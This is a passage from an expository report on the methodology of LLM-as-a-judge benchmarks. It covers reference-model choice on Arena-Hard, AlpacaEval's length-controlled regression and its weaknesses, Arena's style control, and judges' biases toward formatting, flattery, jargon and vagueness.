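Small inconsistencies can reorder models of nearly equal strength. When Xu and colleagues made each of the 20 models the reference in turn, only 20 per cent of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. This figure overstates the instability, because when two nearly equal models swap places, both change rank. Between any two of the rankings, an average of 61 per cent of the models kept the same rank.

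A reference model can produce a misleading ranking even when the judge's verdicts contain no cycles. A steady candidate can still rank above a brilliant but uneven one, and averaging over more prompts doesn't correct that order.

### Replacing the reference model

The simplest way to fix a benchmark near its ceiling is to use a stronger reference model. Arena-Hard v2.0 switched to o3-mini for its hard prompts, and o3-mini turned out to be the most informative of the 22 models in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study. The change restored the spread among good models. DeepSeek's R1 scored 92.3 on the first version. On the new hard prompts, it scores 48.5 and Athene-V2-Chat, an older open model, scores 14.3, according to a table that Liu and colleagues reproduce.

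The room at the top comes at the expense of the bottom. In *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), a single judge, Gemma 4 31B, scored eight open models on both versions of Arena-Hard. (It used its own scoring method, so the results aren't comparable with the published leaderboard.)

| Candidate | Arena-Hard v0.1 (%) | Arena-Hard v2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81 | 50 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 53 | 15 |
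| SmolLM3-3B | 24 | 4 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 7 | 1 |

The gap between Olmo-3-7B-Think and SmolLM3-3B is 29 points on the old version and 11 on the new one. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which ten weak experimental models all score between 1.9 and 11.2 on v2.0, eight of them between 3.3 and 5.9. With the new reference model, weak models' scores bunch near the bottom of the scale, the reverse of a ceiling effect, so a developer of small models would learn more from the old one.

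Scores against a new reference model also can't be compared directly with old scores. If only the reference model's strength had changed, the Bradley-Terry model would predict the same Elo drop for every candidate, and a single conversion would translate old scores into new ones. In the table above, the drop is about 250 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 320 for Olmo-3-7B-Think. Some of that difference is noise, but the prompts also changed, and the newer ones may suit some candidates better. A benchmark that replaced only the reference model could have the old candidates' stored answers judged again. If the prompts change too, somebody has to run the old candidates again, which may be impossible if their developers have retired them.

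Scores against a new reference model can approach the ceiling within about a year. Arena-Hard v2.0 came out in 2025, and by January 2026 its creative-writing set was already close to its ceiling, though its hard prompts still had a fair amount of room. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) listed scores for six strong models on both sets that month. On creative writing, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 92.2, about where R1 had stood on the first version a year earlier. The highest score on the hard prompts was Gemini 3 Pro's 72.6, a lead of about 170 Elo points over the reference model.

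Two months later, the hard prompts left less room for higher scores. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, reported 88.2 on them for a small NVIDIA model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and no adjustment for style. This doesn't show that the model is better than Gemini 3 Pro, whose score comes from another report. In the paper's table, the NVIDIA model beats a Qwen3.5 model of similar size by 24 points on the hard prompts but trails it by 19 on a test of repairing real software. Stronger models have come out since, so there is probably even less room now.

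The room left for higher scores also depends on the judge. Kargi and Salinas (2026) point out in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* that Gemini 2.5 scored either 79.0 or 49.1 per cent on the benchmark's leaderboard in May 2026, depending on the judge. It ranked second with one judge and eighth with the other.

### More opponents, or none

Using several reference models makes a ranking less dependent on any one of them, but each additional one requires another full evaluation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues started with one random reference model and added the others one at a time. A single random model had an average tau of 0.92 with the all-pairs ranking, so the other 21 could add at most 0.08. Choosing o3 instead of a random model lowers tau by 0.10. Choosing one reference model carefully therefore matters more than adding many others. In their tests, a small pilot with ten prompts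 and at least three candidates was enough to identify the worst reference models.

Another approach is to compare the candidate with many opponents of different strengths and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results. Kargi and Salinas did this with 55 models and prompts from Arena, comparing each model with opponents from across the range of strengths. They also kept the judge's margin of preference, so a narrow win counted as a probability slightly above one half instead of a full win. Their ratings differed from those based on human votes by 17.9 Elo points on average. Lushtaku and colleagues used a similar method with fewer comparisons, and their ratings were off by 54 points, which is more than the gap between many neighbours on a leaderboard.

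All-pairs designs do the most to reduce dependence on a single reference model, but they also need the most comparisons. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, comparing all 20 models with one another raised Kendall's tau with Arena's ranking from 0.821 to 0.863, using length-controlled scores in both cases. This reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order from 17 to 13, out of 190. The improvement is modest for ten times as many comparisons, and length control alone had already reduced the number from 35 to 17.

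A tournament can get most of the benefit of comparing every pair of models with far fewer match-ups. SWIM, a tournament designed by Xu and colleagues, first compares a new model with one of middling strength, then with a stronger or weaker one depending on the result, until it has narrowed down the new model's place in the ranking. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 100 takes 7 match-ups instead of 99, and SWIM's rankings agreed with Arena's almost exactly as well as those from the all-pairs design.

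Developers often don't need a leaderboard. If they want to know whether a new version is better than the old one, they can have the judge compare the two directly. In the ten-prompt example, that would have given A seven wins to three, with all ten prompts informative. If the judge prefers the new version on 55 per cent of prompts and there are no ties, 617 prompts are enough to detect the difference, and each needs one comparison instead of the two needed with a reference model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend direct comparison whenever there is an obvious model to compare against, such as the method that a new one is meant to improve on. They also recommend it for evaluations of up to three models, since comparing three models with one another takes three comparisons per prompt, the same as comparing each of them with an outside reference model.

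## What does length control correct, and what does it miss?

Comparing two versions of a model directly removes the need for a reference model, but the judge may still favour whichever version writes more. Dubois and colleagues measured this effect in 2024 by running GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval's prompts with extra instructions. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9 per cent when it was instructed to be as concise as possible, and 64.3 per cent when it was instructed to give as much detail as possible. A developer could therefore gain 14 points over an even 50 per cent by adding one sentence to the prompt.

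Newer judges also tend to prefer long answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that on one set of medical questions, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after accounting for which model wrote it. Some of this advantage may be deserved, since a longer medical answer can also be more complete.

### The regression

To estimate how a candidate would score at the reference model's length, Dubois and colleagues use a logistic regression, which adds up several influences in log-odds and turns the total into a probability. The reference model is the same for every candidate, so its own terms drop out. What remains is

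P(win) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × γ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

- **Model.** θ is the candidate's general advantage over the reference model.
- **Length.** On each prompt, d is the length of the candidate's answer minus the length of the reference answer, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The function tanh levels off as its input grows (tanh(1) is 0.76, tanh(2) is 0.96 and tanh(3) is 0.995), so going from long to very long adds little. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts go with length.
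- **Prompt difficulty.** γ reflects how hard the prompt is for the reference model, and ψ how much that affects the candidate's chances. If GPT-4 Turbo is weak at some kind of task, most candidates will do better there.

Dubois and colleagues first fit all the leaderboard's models together to get one difficulty value per prompt. They then estimate θ, φ and ψ for each candidate separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. A candidate's length coefficient therefore depends on its own 805 verdicts. It is positive if the candidate does better on prompts where its answers are longer relative to the reference model's.

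The last step is to set d to zero on every prompt. The length term vanishes, and the average of the remaining predictions is the length-controlled win rate:

100 × (1/N) × Σ σ(θ + ψ × γ).

Leaving out the difficulty term, suppose θ is 0.2, φ is 0.8, and the candidate's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference answer. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, the total is 0.81, and the predicted chance of a win is 69 per cent. Without the length term, the total is 0.2 and the chance is 55 per cent. The candidate is still ahead, but the length term accounted for about three-quarters of its original lead in log-odds.

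The result keeps the symmetry of an ordinary win rate, so 50 per cent still means parity with the reference model.

### Results on the 2024 leaderboard

Length control greatly reduced GPT-4 Turbo's swing between concise and detailed answers, but it worked less well for some other models.

| Candidate | Uncorrected, concise to detailed (%) | Length-controlled, concise to detailed (%) |
|---|---|---|
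| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.9 to 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 23.0 to 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 21.6 to 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 18.2 to 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 15.8 to 22.0 |

After the correction, the older GPT-4 still gained 12 points from writing more, down from 14. Percentage points understate the improvement because the model's scores moved closer to the middle of the scale. In log-odds, the gain fell by about 40 per cent, compared with almost 80 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. Part of the remaining gain may be fair, since a model that tries to be concise can leave out something useful.

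The correction also reordered the leaderboard. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the reference model's, gained 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent. A model from the company Snorkel wrote longer answers than the reference model. Its win rate fell from 34.9 to 30.0 per cent, and it dropped eight places.

The new ranking agreed better with people's votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test, which repeats the comparison on resampled data, gave a p-value of 0.07 for the improvement, suggestive but above the usual threshold of 0.05.

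### Ways to game the correction

Dubois and colleagues also tested whether their own method could be gamed. They took a set of GPT-4 answers, left unchanged those that were much better than the reference answers and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7 per cent, appropriately low for a model that mostly returns fragments. But nearly all the losses came with very short answers, so the regression attributed them to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9 per cent at equal length.

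To fix this, they added regularisation, a penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term first. This lowered the score to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the uncorrected score.

Two simpler corrections also had problems. One averages the win rate on prompts where the candidate wrote more with the win rate on prompts where it wrote less. Truncation raised that score by 40.8 points. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. Truncation raised this score by only 3.6 points, but the result is no longer a win rate, and its correlation with Arena was slightly lower, at 0.96.

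A developer can also influence the length-controlled score without making any answers worse. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from researchers at Meta and New York University, describes a small Llama 3 model trained to obey word limits. When the researchers varied the limit, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 23 to 29 per cent. At the best limit, it scored about the same as Mistral Medium and higher than the original Llama 3 model.

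The same paper argues that many requests have no single correct length. Someone who asks for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff might want two sentences to read on a phone or several pages for an article. There is no particular reason to treat GPT-4 Turbo's usual length as the right one.

The researchers therefore put a word limit into each prompt and counted any answer over the limit as a loss. GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version broke the limit on 49.3 per cent of prompts and won 29.2 per cent of comparisons, while Llama 3 70B broke it on 10.2 per cent and won 38.5 per cent. Among answers that kept to the limit, GPT-4 Turbo won about 58 per cent and Llama about 43 per cent, although the two models kept to it on different sets of prompts. Llama probably came out ahead because it obeyed the limits more often, which is useful but isn't the same as writing good answers.

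### When longer answers are better

The regression can separate length from quality only if no factor left out of it makes some of a candidate's answers both longer and better. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment that used a similar analysis on people's documents, calls this assumption strong. It could fail for a language model. For example, a candidate that knows a lot about winter camping and little about tax law will probably write longer and better answers about camping. The difficulty term doesn't fix this, because it describes what is hard for the reference model. The regression will then count some of the candidate's knowledge as an effect of length.

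Length and quality are sometimes almost impossible to tell apart. In the human comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output that the researchers designed to be better was also longer in 99.3 per cent of pairs. No regression on those pairs could separate a preference for length from a preference for quality.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information. They split an answer's quality into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information it contains. In one test, they replaced each of GPT-4's answers with three copies of itself, which tripled the length without adding information. The win rate of these longer answers against the originals fell below 50 per cent, so the judge evidently wasn't rewarding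 length alone.

They also proposed matching answers by length instead of adjusting the scores afterwards. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers for each prompt, one in each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares the candidate's answer with the reference answer in the same band. People also judged the comparisons, with the following results for three styles of GPT-4 answer.

| Style of answer | People (%) | Judge, uncorrected (%) | Judge, length-controlled (%) | People, matched lengths (%) | Judge, matched lengths (%) |
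|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Length control is meant to predict verdicts on answers of equal length, so its scores are better compared with people's verdicts on matched answers. Against those, it is off by about 6 points on average, and by 9.5 for the third style. Hu and colleagues report a larger average gap, 16 points, but they compare the scores with the verdicts in the first column, where people saw answers of unequal length and, like the judge, strongly preferred the long ones. The third style gained 20 points over GPT-4's ordinary answers before the correction and nothing after it. People preferred that style even at matched lengths, so in this case length control did remove credit for real quality.

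In the uncorrected columns, going from concise to detailed answers raised the win rate by 50 points when the AI judged and by 51 when people did. If the AI judge is meant to predict what people prefer, it had hardly any length bias to remove.

Matched references also have weaknesses. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer to a set length may change its quality. A 200-word band can also pair a 30-word answer with a 180-word one, which may be why concise answers still lost seven times in ten.

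Matching can introduce new differences too. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test for judges, removed some items so that the longer answer would no longer win most of the time. In an early version, this left human annotators unanimous on 16 per cent of items in one group and 54 per cent in another, so a judge that was good at close calls would have looked biased about length.

Even so, matched references help show whether a gain comes from length. Hu and colleagues tested three Tülu 2 models before and after DPO, which trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and tends to make them write more. The largest model gained 8.3 points on ordinary AlpacaEval and 7.0 with matched references. In log-odds, matching removed about a third of that model's gain and nearly half of the gain for each of the two smaller models, so most of the improvement was not due to length, at least for the largest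 model.

### Candidates that always write more

The regression estimates the effect of length from differences between prompts. If a candidate writes more than the reference model on every prompt, the data contain no comparisons at equal length, so the length-controlled score is an extrapolation.

For example, suppose a candidate's answers are 300 words longer on average, and the standard deviation of the difference is 100 words. On prompts where the candidate writes 200, 300 or 400 extra words, the length feature is 0.96, 0.995 or 0.999. Because these values are all close to 1, the regression can estimate the sum θ + φ but not θ and φ separately. A fit with θ = 0.2 and φ = 0.8 predicts almost the same verdicts as one with θ = 1 and φ = 0, but the first gives a length-controlled win rate of 55 per cent and the second gives 73 per cent.

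The regularisation that guards against truncated answers penalises large values of φ, so it will favour the second. A candidate that always writes more then keeps nearly all the benefit of its length, even though it is the kind that most needs correcting.

Simpler checks can have a related problem. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) trained six medical models, all of which write longer answers than the models they started from. The largest beat its starting model 89.7 per cent of the time. To see whether length was responsible, the paper tested whether the judge's preference grew with the ratio of the two answers' lengths, and found almost no relationship for this model. Length may not have affected the judge's preference. But if nearly all the new answers were already much longer, the same result could mean that the advantage of length had levelled off.

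### Few losses near the ceiling

When a candidate wins almost every comparison, the regression has few losses from which to learn the effect of length. The size of the problem follows from the standard errors for high win rates. Let t be the length feature, tanh(d/s), with mean m and standard deviation v across the prompts. If the chance of winning, p, is about the same on every prompt, then

standard error of φ ≈ 1/(v√(np(1−p))),

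standard error of θ ≈ √(1 + m²/v²)/√(np(1−p)).

The second formula gives the standard error of the length-controlled score in log-odds, leaving out the difficulty term. Without length control the standard error would be 1/√(np(1−p)), so the correction multiplies it by √(1 + m²/v²). This factor is 1 when the candidate's answers are as long as the reference model's on average, and it grows as the candidate's average length moves away from the reference model's in either direction.

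Suppose the candidate's answers to 805 prompts are one standard deviation longer on average, and the length differences follow a bell curve. Then m is about 0.55, v is about 0.50, and length control makes the standard error about one and a half times as large.

| Win rate before correction (%) | Losses | Standard error of φ | Standard error without length control (Elo points) | Standard error with length control (Elo points) |
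|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 403 | 0.14 | 12 | 18 |
| 90 | 81 | 0.24 | 20 | 30 |
| 95 | 40 | 0.33 | 28 | 42 |
| 98 | 16 | 0.51 | 44 | 65 |

If the true value of φ is 0.8 and the candidate wins 98 per cent of the time, the estimate of φ could easily come out near 0 or near 1.6. The corrected win rate would then be 98.0 or 95.3 per cent, when the right answer is 96.9. That range of 2.7 percentage points covers about 150 Elo points.

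These figures are approximate, partly because AlpacaEval 2 averages probabilities. Regularisation makes the estimate of φ more stable by pulling it towards zero. With few losses, even a weak penalty has more influence on the result, so a steadier estimate may just mean that the correction is too small. At a win rate of exactly 100 per cent, the verdicts contain no information about φ.

A few unusual losses can also distort the correction. Refusals from an overcautious filter, for example, are short and lose, so they raise φ. If the candidate's other answers are about as long as the reference model's, the length-controlled score will partly cancel the losses from the refusals. If the candidate usually writes more, the higher φ will wrongly lower its score on all the other prompts.

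Dubois and colleagues' tests don't cover this situation, because the highest score on their leaderboard in March 2024 was the reference model's 50 per cent. Rules of thumb for sample size don't help much either. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) uses the same kind of regression and recommends about 400 items per comparison. That may be enough for two similar systems, but at a 98 per cent win rate, 400 items would include only eight losses.

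### Does length control bring rankings closer to people's?

Defenders of length control can reply that it was only meant to remove one known effect. Dubois and colleagues describe equal length as a simplifying assumption and don't claim to fix the judge's other faults. On this view, the method is worth using if it makes scores harder to inflate and brings rankings closer to human rankings.

There is good evidence that length control reduces the inflation of win rates by longer answers. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detail raises its win rate by 14 points without the correction and by less than 2 with it. The evidence that length control improves rankings is mixed. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of 20 models, it halved the number of pairs ranked in the wrong order. Other studies found correlations with Arena well below 0.98. Li and colleagues got 0.92 on 20 models, *Auto-Arena* (2024) got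 0.82 on nine, and *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) reports only 0.30 on ten. Correlations from so few models are unreliable, and these three studies don't give the uncorrected AlpacaEval figure, so they can't show whether length control helped.

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) reports correlations with Arena for 23 mostly newer models. The correlation was 0.815 with length control and 0.839 without it. Against a version of Arena's ranking that adjusts for style, it was 0.746 with length control and 0.761 without it. Differences this small could be due to chance, but length control no longer produced the improvement seen in 2024.

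Length control moved some models closer to their human ranking and others further from it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which people ranked first of the 23, fell from 71.7 to 53.9 per cent and from first place to third, behind Gemini 1.5 Flash, which people ranked ninth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which people ranked fourth, rose from 13th place to 10th.

Length control did help when Liu, Liu and Cohan averaged each model's rank with its rank on IFEval, a test in which a program checks whether answers follow precise instructions. The combined ranking's correlation with style-adjusted Arena was 0.925 with length control and 0.891 without it. The claim that length control improves agreement with people holds up reasonably well for the models of early 2024, but results for later models give it little support unless the ranking is combined with one from another test.

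Length control also doesn't change any individual verdict, as Ayyagari (2026) points out in *Pinned and Still Unstable*. It can still help check a surprising result. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models with an expected winner and found two where every judge preferred the other model. One of these upsets remained after length control, but the other may have been due to length.

### Alternatives from 2025 and 2026

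Arena-Hard v2.0 can include length as an extra term in its Bradley-Terry fit. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses this option to compare four ways of training a small Qwen3 model. On the hard prompts, length control lowers the score of the paper's own method from 20.4 to 17.3 per cent, still ahead of the other three, at 16.9, 16.6 and 14.1. Its lead over the runner-up amounts to about two prompts. Because this correction also comes from a regression on the verdicts, it has the same problems with extrapolation and rare losses.

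A fixed charge for length avoids those difficulties. HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, scores each answer against a list of criteria instead of comparing it with another answer. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the adjustment as

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length − 2,000),

with the score between 0 and 1 and the length in characters. KMed-31B, a medical model whose answers average about 4,400 characters, loses about 7 points out of 100. GPT-5.6-sol, at about 3,100 characters, loses about 3. The charge is the same for every model, so it works even for a candidate that always writes more or almost always succeeds.

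However, a length penalty lowers the score equally for useful and useless words, and the neutral length is a matter of choice. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) instead sets the neutral length at the median of ten models' answers, which is 1,151 characters for its standardised cases. It also keeps the score at zero for any answer with a safety-critical error, so a dangerous answer can't earn points by being short.

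Such choices can change which model wins. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues applied OpenAI's adjustment to the original HealthBench, about half of the gain from their medical training remained. One of their models went from leading Google's MedGemma by 1.4 points to trailing it by 2.2.

Developers can also adjust a system's answers to suit the length-control formula. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system that scored worst on HealthBench Professional when its answers were under 2,000 characters, because they left out required content. Its developers told it to cut filler but keep details such as drug doses and warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score rose. If the content stayed the same, doctors would probably welcome the change, so the length penalty may have encouraged better answers here.

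*Judging the Judges* (2026) measures the effect of length by experiment. It pairs an answer with a padded version of itself, and separately pairs a complete answer with a truncated one. Three of its five judges favoured the padded answer, while Claude slightly favoured the unpadded one. All four of these judges usually preferred the complete answer to the truncated one. A length correction that suits one judge may therefore be wrong for another.

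However, rewriting an answer can change more than its length. *RATE* (2024), a method for testing the reward models used in training, therefore rewrites each answer twice, for instance first longer and then shorter again. It compares the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting appear in both. Its estimates differed substantially from those based on a single rewrite.

A second measure that doesn't reward length can also help. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), researchers removed internal features linked to empathy from a Gemma model, and a GPT-4o judge's score for one kind of empathy fell by 0.40. Most of that drop was associated with shorter answers, and only 0.13 remained when they held length and prompt constant. They based their conclusion on a separate classifier that didn't reward length and still showed a drop.

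None of these methods directly measures how much more credit the judge gives for length than people do. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating language learners' writing, shows how to do this with simulated data. It subtracts the human score from the judge's score for each text and regresses the difference on length. In the simulated data, length correlated at 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the judge's, and each additional standard deviation of length raised the judge's score by 0.23 points relative to the human score. A correction based on that difference would keep the credit that people also give to longer answers. It requires human scores for at least a sample of the texts, and most developers use a judge to avoid that expense.

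## Which style and formatting effects remain?

A judge may well prefer an answer with headings, bold phrases and bullet points to one that gives the same advice at the same length in plain paragraphs, and length control won't correct for that. The best-known correction for formatting comes from Chatbot Arena, where the judges are people. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high there and Anthropic's Claude models surprisingly low. *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 post from LMSYS, the group that ran the site, introduced style control to estimate how much of this was due to presentation.

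### Arena's style control

Style control adds terms to Arena's Bradley-Terry model, one for each measured difference between the answers of models A and B:

log-odds = s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

Here z₁ compares the lengths of the answers, and the other three compare how many lists, headers and bold passages they contain. Models write these in markdown, a simple notation that websites turn into formatted text. A computer estimates the coefficients γ and the strengths together, but the leaderboard shows only the strengths, which predict how two models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

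Each z starts as a difference divided by a sum,

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B),

which LMSYS then rescales so that the coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word fragments) get 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens get 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The formula suits length better than formatting. One list against none gives 1, the largest possible value, and so does twenty lists against none.

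LMSYS fitted the model to people's votes with different sets of style terms.

| Style terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A length coefficient of 0.249 means that between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation ahead on the length measure wins about 56 per cent of the time. With the same lead on the list measure, it wins under 51 per cent of the time. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and the markdown effects were minor.

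The second row shows how much a coefficient depends on the other variables in the regression. Leaving out length more than triples the list coefficient, because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

Small coefficients can still move a model several places on the leaderboard. A model one standard deviation ahead on all three markdown measures gains 0.074 in log-odds, or about 13 Elo points, and neighbouring models are often separated by less.

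| Model | Rank without control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On Arena's harder prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for first.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added controls for the number of emoji and the answer's tone, which Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, though this raw figure includes the effect of any other advantages those answers had. With the extra controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. The length coefficient was 0.238, almost the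 same as in 2024.

The number of emoji made almost no difference, whether or not the regression included length and formatting. This seems to conflict with *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), which reports that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all strongly favor lists, links, bold text and emoji. The Arena regression may attribute the appeal of emoji to the cheerful tone of the answers that contain them.

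The value of a tone also depends on the request, which a single coefficient for each tone can't represent. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65 per cent of the time, probably because some visitors ask a model to insult them for fun and are disappointed by a polite refusal.

The main correction still does not seem to account for tone. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* released new votes in July 2025, with token and markdown counts as the style-control data. It also found that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time.

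Arena had made style control the default by August 2025, when it exempted its new search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there. Style control was still the default view for text in November 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Arena publishes the text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control, so readers can see how much difference it makes.

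### Style control in Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard's documentation announced style control for the first version of the benchmark, and the official v2.0 set-up also uses it. The regression has the same form, but it uses the AI judge's verdicts instead of people's votes, and every comparison includes the reference model.

Suppose a candidate wins 80 per cent of comparisons, which is 1.39 in log-odds. If its heavier formatting and longer answers contribute 0.5 of that on every prompt, controlling for style lowers its log-odds to 0.89 and its win rate to 71 per cent.

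Arena-Hard needs its own coefficients because formatting may affect its judge's choices much more than those of Arena's visitors. It estimates one set for all candidates, whereas AlpacaEval 2 estimates a separate length coefficient for each. Sharing one set helps near the ceiling, because a candidate with a 98 per cent win rate has few losses to estimate from and weaker candidates have more.

The correction assumes that style affects the judge equally whichever candidate wrote the answer. If the judge relies on formatting mainly when two answers are otherwise close, a coefficient estimated from middling candidates will be too large for one that is far ahead, and the correction will subtract too much.

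### Experiments that change only the style

A regression on models' original answers can't show what caused a verdict, because a well-formatted answer may also have better content. Researchers can address this by rewriting an answer in another style and having a judge compare the two versions.

*Judging the Judges* pairs markdown answers with plain-prose versions of the same content and shows each pair to the judges in both orders. Its bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. If ties count as half a win, each score corresponds to a win rate for the markdown version.

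| Judge | Bias score | Win rate for markdown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 55 |

A candidate that copied a plain-prose reference model's answers and added markdown would therefore probably score about 88 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Position made almost no difference to these judges. Markdown mattered more than length for four of them, but length mattered slightly more for Llama.

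Two people also compared 30 of the pairs and preferred markdown 57 per cent of the time on average. GPT-4o preferred it in 53 per cent of the same pairs, and the other four judges in 73 to 97 per cent. With so few pairs, the human figure could easily be 15 points off. An error that large would account for most of the gap between the people and the judge at 73 per cent, but less than half of the gap between them and the judge at 97 per cent.

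When two answers have identical content, even a slight preference for bullet points can decide between them, so an 88 per cent win rate doesn't show that the judge would choose a much worse answer because it had bullet points. Measuring how large a difference in quality formatting can outweigh requires an experiment that varies both.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, came close to doing that on the first version of Arena-Hard. They took the answers from a small Llama 3 model that had scored well, applied one change at a time to all of them, and measured how much of the original score each change removed.

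- Making the wording bland and repetitive cost 8 per cent of the score.
- Changing one important fact in each answer cost 13 per cent.
- Compressing each answer as far as possible cost 63 per cent.
- Rewriting the answers in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone cost 96 per cent.

If the model's win rate had started at 50 per cent, it would have fallen to 43.5 per cent with a factual error in every answer, 18.5 per cent with compressed answers and 2 per cent with sarcastic ones.

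The comparison makes the judge look a little worse than it should. People would probably mark down obnoxious answers too, and severe compression can remove useful explanation even though the rewriting model was told to keep every factual claim. The judge in this test was GPT-4o-mini, a small model that may have missed many of the errors. But whether it missed them or gave them little weight, a candidate could be wrong in every answer and lose only about an eighth of its score.

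Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to rate style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness separately. Across the candidates, the style rating correlated with the overall score at 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This evidence is weaker than that from the edited answers, because a judge that rates an answer highly overall may raise its style rating as a result.

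### Lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison of models with people. The researchers rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. To add jargon, for example, they turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". They rewrote each answer twice, as *RATE* recommends. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the majority decided the result.

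The researchers tested three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four reward models. Overall, the models' preferences differed from those of the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs.

The gap between AI judges and people varied by feature. The AI judges chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The judges also differed from people on vagueness, preferring answers that touched on many points without saying anything specific. Reward models disagreed with people most on vagueness and jargon, differing on more than half of the pairs.

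On lists, however, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 per cent of pairs, and they preferred lists about as often as people did. This conflicts with *Judging the Judges*, which found near-indifference to markdown. Bharadwaj and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they had more pairs and more people, though they tested only lists, on short questions from Arena.

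A disagreement rate can exaggerate a bias. If people prefer flattering answers half the time, a judge with no bias for or against flattery would still disagree with them about half the time, unless it could predict which individual answers they liked. Comparing how often people and the judge prefer flattering answers is better, and it still shows a large gap.

Some of these preferences probably come from human choices in the training data. In a sample of the data behind the four reward models, people chose the answer with a list 65.5 per cent of the time when only one of the two answers had one. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. A model trained on many such choices can learn to treat jargon as a sign of a good answer and then apply that rule far more consistently than people do. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that a reward model acquired a strong format preference from biased examples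 that made up less than 1 per cent of its training data.

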